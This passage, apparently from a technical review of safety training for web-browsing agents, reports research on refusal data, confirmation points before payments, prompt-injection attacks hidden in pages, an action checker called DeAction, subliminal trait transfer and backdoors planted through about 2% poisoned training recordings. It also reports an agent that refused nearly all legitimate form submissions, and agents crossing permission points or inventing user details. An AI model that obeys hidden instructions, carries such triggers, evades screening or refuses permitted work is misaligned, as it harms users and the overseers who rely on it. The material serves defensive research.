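The opening sentence lowers the agent's success rate only slightly, but it isn't part of the model, so anyone who downloads the agent and runs it without the sentence gets the unprotected version. Companies that sell access to a closed model often don't let customers write the start of its response, so for GPT-4o mini and Gemini the team had to add the text to the user's prompt.

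The researchers suggest that trained agents still recognize harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful from harmless text. In the trained Llama agent, the probe detected harm on average across the request, but not at the last word before the agent responded. PING restored the signal at that point. The interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because when the researchers pushed the agent's activity far enough in the probe's direction to make it refuse 96% of harmful tasks, it also refused 98% of harmless ones. The direction may represent refusal in general rather than recognition of harm.

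### Teaching an agent to decline

Developers can also put refusals into the training data. Awadallah and colleagues did this for Fara1.5, in part by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, such as an instruction to select a text box with a screen that has none. The correct response is to say that the instruction can't be carried out. The pairs came from Jedi, an open grounding dataset, and GPT-5.2 removed those where the instruction was possible. These examples supply some of the refusals that datasets of completed tasks lack, but each covers a single screen rather than a long task that turns out to be impossible.

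Second, the team took the harmful tasks in WebTailBench-Refusals, their own safety benchmark, and had a model write variants of each with different wording and context. They wanted Fara1.5 to learn the kinds of request to refuse instead of memorizing phrases.

Safety and instruction-following examples together make up only 0.1% of the Fara1.5 training samples, or roughly 2,000 out of nearly 2 million. All three Fara1.5 models still refused all 111 tasks in WebTailBench-Refusals.

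This result is weaker than it seems because the refusal examples were variants of the benchmark's own tasks. It shows that the models learned to refuse those kinds of requests, but it is much weaker evidence about kinds of harm the benchmark leaves out. The team also tested the models on an internal set of harmful requests and web pages with hidden malicious instructions. They report an improvement over Fara-7B on direct harmful requests and continued robustness to the hidden instructions, but publish no rates.

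It is also unclear how much the 0.1% contributed. Fara1.5 is based on Qwen3.5, which may already have refused many of these tasks, and the team doesn't report a version trained without the safety examples. If so few examples can prevent the losses Hahm and colleagues found, there is little reason to leave them out.

### When to stop and ask

Refusals don't help with a legitimate request that the agent shouldn't complete on its own. A user who asks for a hotel room may want to see the price before paying for it. Fara1.5's critical points, where the agent must ask the user first, are meant for such cases. A model judge classifies each task by three questions:

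- Has the user given permission for the irreversible action, such as a payment?
- Has the user supplied all the details of the task, such as the dates?
- Has the user supplied the personal information that the site requires, such as a name and email address?

Three yes-or-no questions give eight cases. The table applies them to a hotel booking.

| Permission to book | Booking details | Personal information | What the agent should do |
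|---|---|---|---|
| No | Missing | Missing | Ask for both, then ask before booking |
| No | Complete | Missing | Ask for the personal information, then ask before booking |
| No | Missing | Complete | Ask for the details, then ask before booking |
| No | Complete | Complete | Fill in everything, then ask before booking |
| Yes | Missing | Missing | Ask for both, then book |
| Yes | Complete | Missing | Ask for any required information, then book |
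| Yes | Missing | Complete | Ask for the details, then book |
| Yes | Complete | Complete | Fill in everything and book without stopping |

The sixth row follows the team's general rule that the agent should pause wherever something is missing. The team's own entry for this case instead has the agent fill in what it knows and submit, which works only if the form doesn't require anything more.

One of the team's examples is a request to book the Standard room on a hotel's site from December 20 to 25. The request includes no personal information and no permission to book. The agent should select the room and dates, continue to the guest form, and ask the user for the name and email address the form requires. If a later page requires a phone number, the agent should ask for that too. At the final button, it should ask whether to book and click only if the user agrees. If the request had ended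 with "You can submit it", the agent would still have to ask for the missing information but not for permission.

The judge's classification becomes part of the rubric for checking the recording. To collect more examples, the team used 133 real forms made with the online service Tally, with invented user information. This produced 8,505 accepted trajectories, averaging 27 steps. The agent asks the user something in 71% of them.

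In one example, the user authorizes the agent to submit a performance review but doesn't answer a required question about what the colleague could do better. The agent asks the user for the exact comment instead of making one up. Once the user replies, the agent enters the answer and submits the form without asking for permission again.

Training an agent only to stop also causes problems. Fara-7B learned never to go past a critical point. When users supplied all the information for a form and told it to submit, it completed none of the forms, because it treated nearly every one as a privacy risk. A model trained on the new data completed about 80%. Awadallah and colleagues report that Fara1.5 still stops at critical points about as often as Fara-7B, but they don't give the rate.

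Some mistakes remain. The table shows how often a model judge found two of them in flawed attempts at WebTailBench v1.5 tasks.

| Mistake | Fara1.5-4B | Fara1.5-9B | Fara1.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a critical point without permission | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Inventing user details or an action that wasn't possible | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

All three students learned from the same filtered data, so the smaller models' higher rates must come from their more limited ability. Filtering the recordings evidently doesn't guarantee that a small student will be as careful as its teacher.

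Critical points also offer little protection against a user who wants something harmful, because that user will supply the details and permission the agent asks for. The agent still has to recognize harmful requests and refuse them.

### Actions that stray from the request

An agent can also do harm while working on a harmless task. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider an action aligned if it serves the user's request, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as helping to complete the task. A clumsy or unsuccessful action still counts as aligned if it is a genuine attempt.

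Their dataset contains 2,264 actions, which three people labeled with high agreement (a κ of 0.84). Of these, 1,000 strayed from the task:

| Kind of action | Number |
|---|---|
| Following malicious instructions hidden in a page or pop-up | 562 |
| Causing harm by mistake, such as deleting a file | 210 |
| Doing something harmless but irrelevant, such as opening another program | 228 |

These numbers don't show how often agents stray in normal use. For the examples involving attacks, the team kept only recordings in which the attack succeeded. Accidental harm is rare, so they had a model choose a plausible unwanted action, carried it out separately, and inserted it into a normal recording.

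Ning and colleagues also built DeAction, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. A model first approves actions that are clearly part of the task. It examines the others more closely and, if it finds a problem, sends the agent an explanation so it can propose a different action. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the checker, DeAction caught 76.8% of the actions that strayed from the task, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged had strayed.

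The second figure would be much lower in ordinary use. The published scores imply that DeAction flags about 7% of aligned actions. If only 1% of an agent's actions were misaligned, about nine in ten of DeAction's warnings would be false alarms. A false alarm does limited damage, though, since the agent only has to reconsider its action.

DeAction worked well against hidden instructions in live tests with a faster checker, GPT-5.1 Instant. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time without DeAction and 6% with it. For OpenCUA-72B, the rate fell from 32% to 2%. Success on ordinary OSWorld tasks changed by less than 3 points for both agents. The check took about 7 of the 28 seconds in an average step.

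The study doesn't trace these actions to training data. Fewer attacks succeeded against OpenCUA-72B, which was trained on human recordings with reasoning written by Claude, than against Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't suggest that training on recordings makes an agent unusually easy to mislead, but the two agents differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

The same attacks can affect data generation. If a teacher obeys a hidden instruction on a live website and the checks miss it, the student learns to obey such instructions too. A developer could run a program like DeAction on recordings before training, though Ning and colleagues tested it only as a safeguard for agents while they run.

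### Harm that inspection may miss

Data that looks harmless to a careful reviewer can still have harmful effects. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model picked up the fondness for owls, although the data never mentioned animals. Harmful tendencies passed from the first model to the second in the same way. Language models used as judges could not reliably detect the traits in the data.

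The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so it is less of a concern for a pipeline like Fara1.5's, where GPT-5.4 teaches a version of Qwen3.5. An agent that trains on recordings made by its own earlier versions is more exposed. However, the experiments used text models and a small image classifier, and nobody seems to have tested whether clicks and screenshots also transmit traits.

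Deliberate tampering with training data can make agents unsafe. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues altered recordings used to train agents that browse the web or call other software, creating a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the agent meets a certain trigger. Altering as little as 2% of the recordings made an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. An attacker could also plant the harmful instructions in web pages that the teacher visits, without access to the dataset. Two models that screen for unsafe content and one defense that examines the trained model's weights failed to stop the behavior. Ordinary tests would probably miss it too, because the agent works normally without the trigger.

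An attacker who can run the same screening models can also revise the tampered recordings until they pass. Passing the screen is therefore not strong evidence that recordings from an unknown source are safe to train on.
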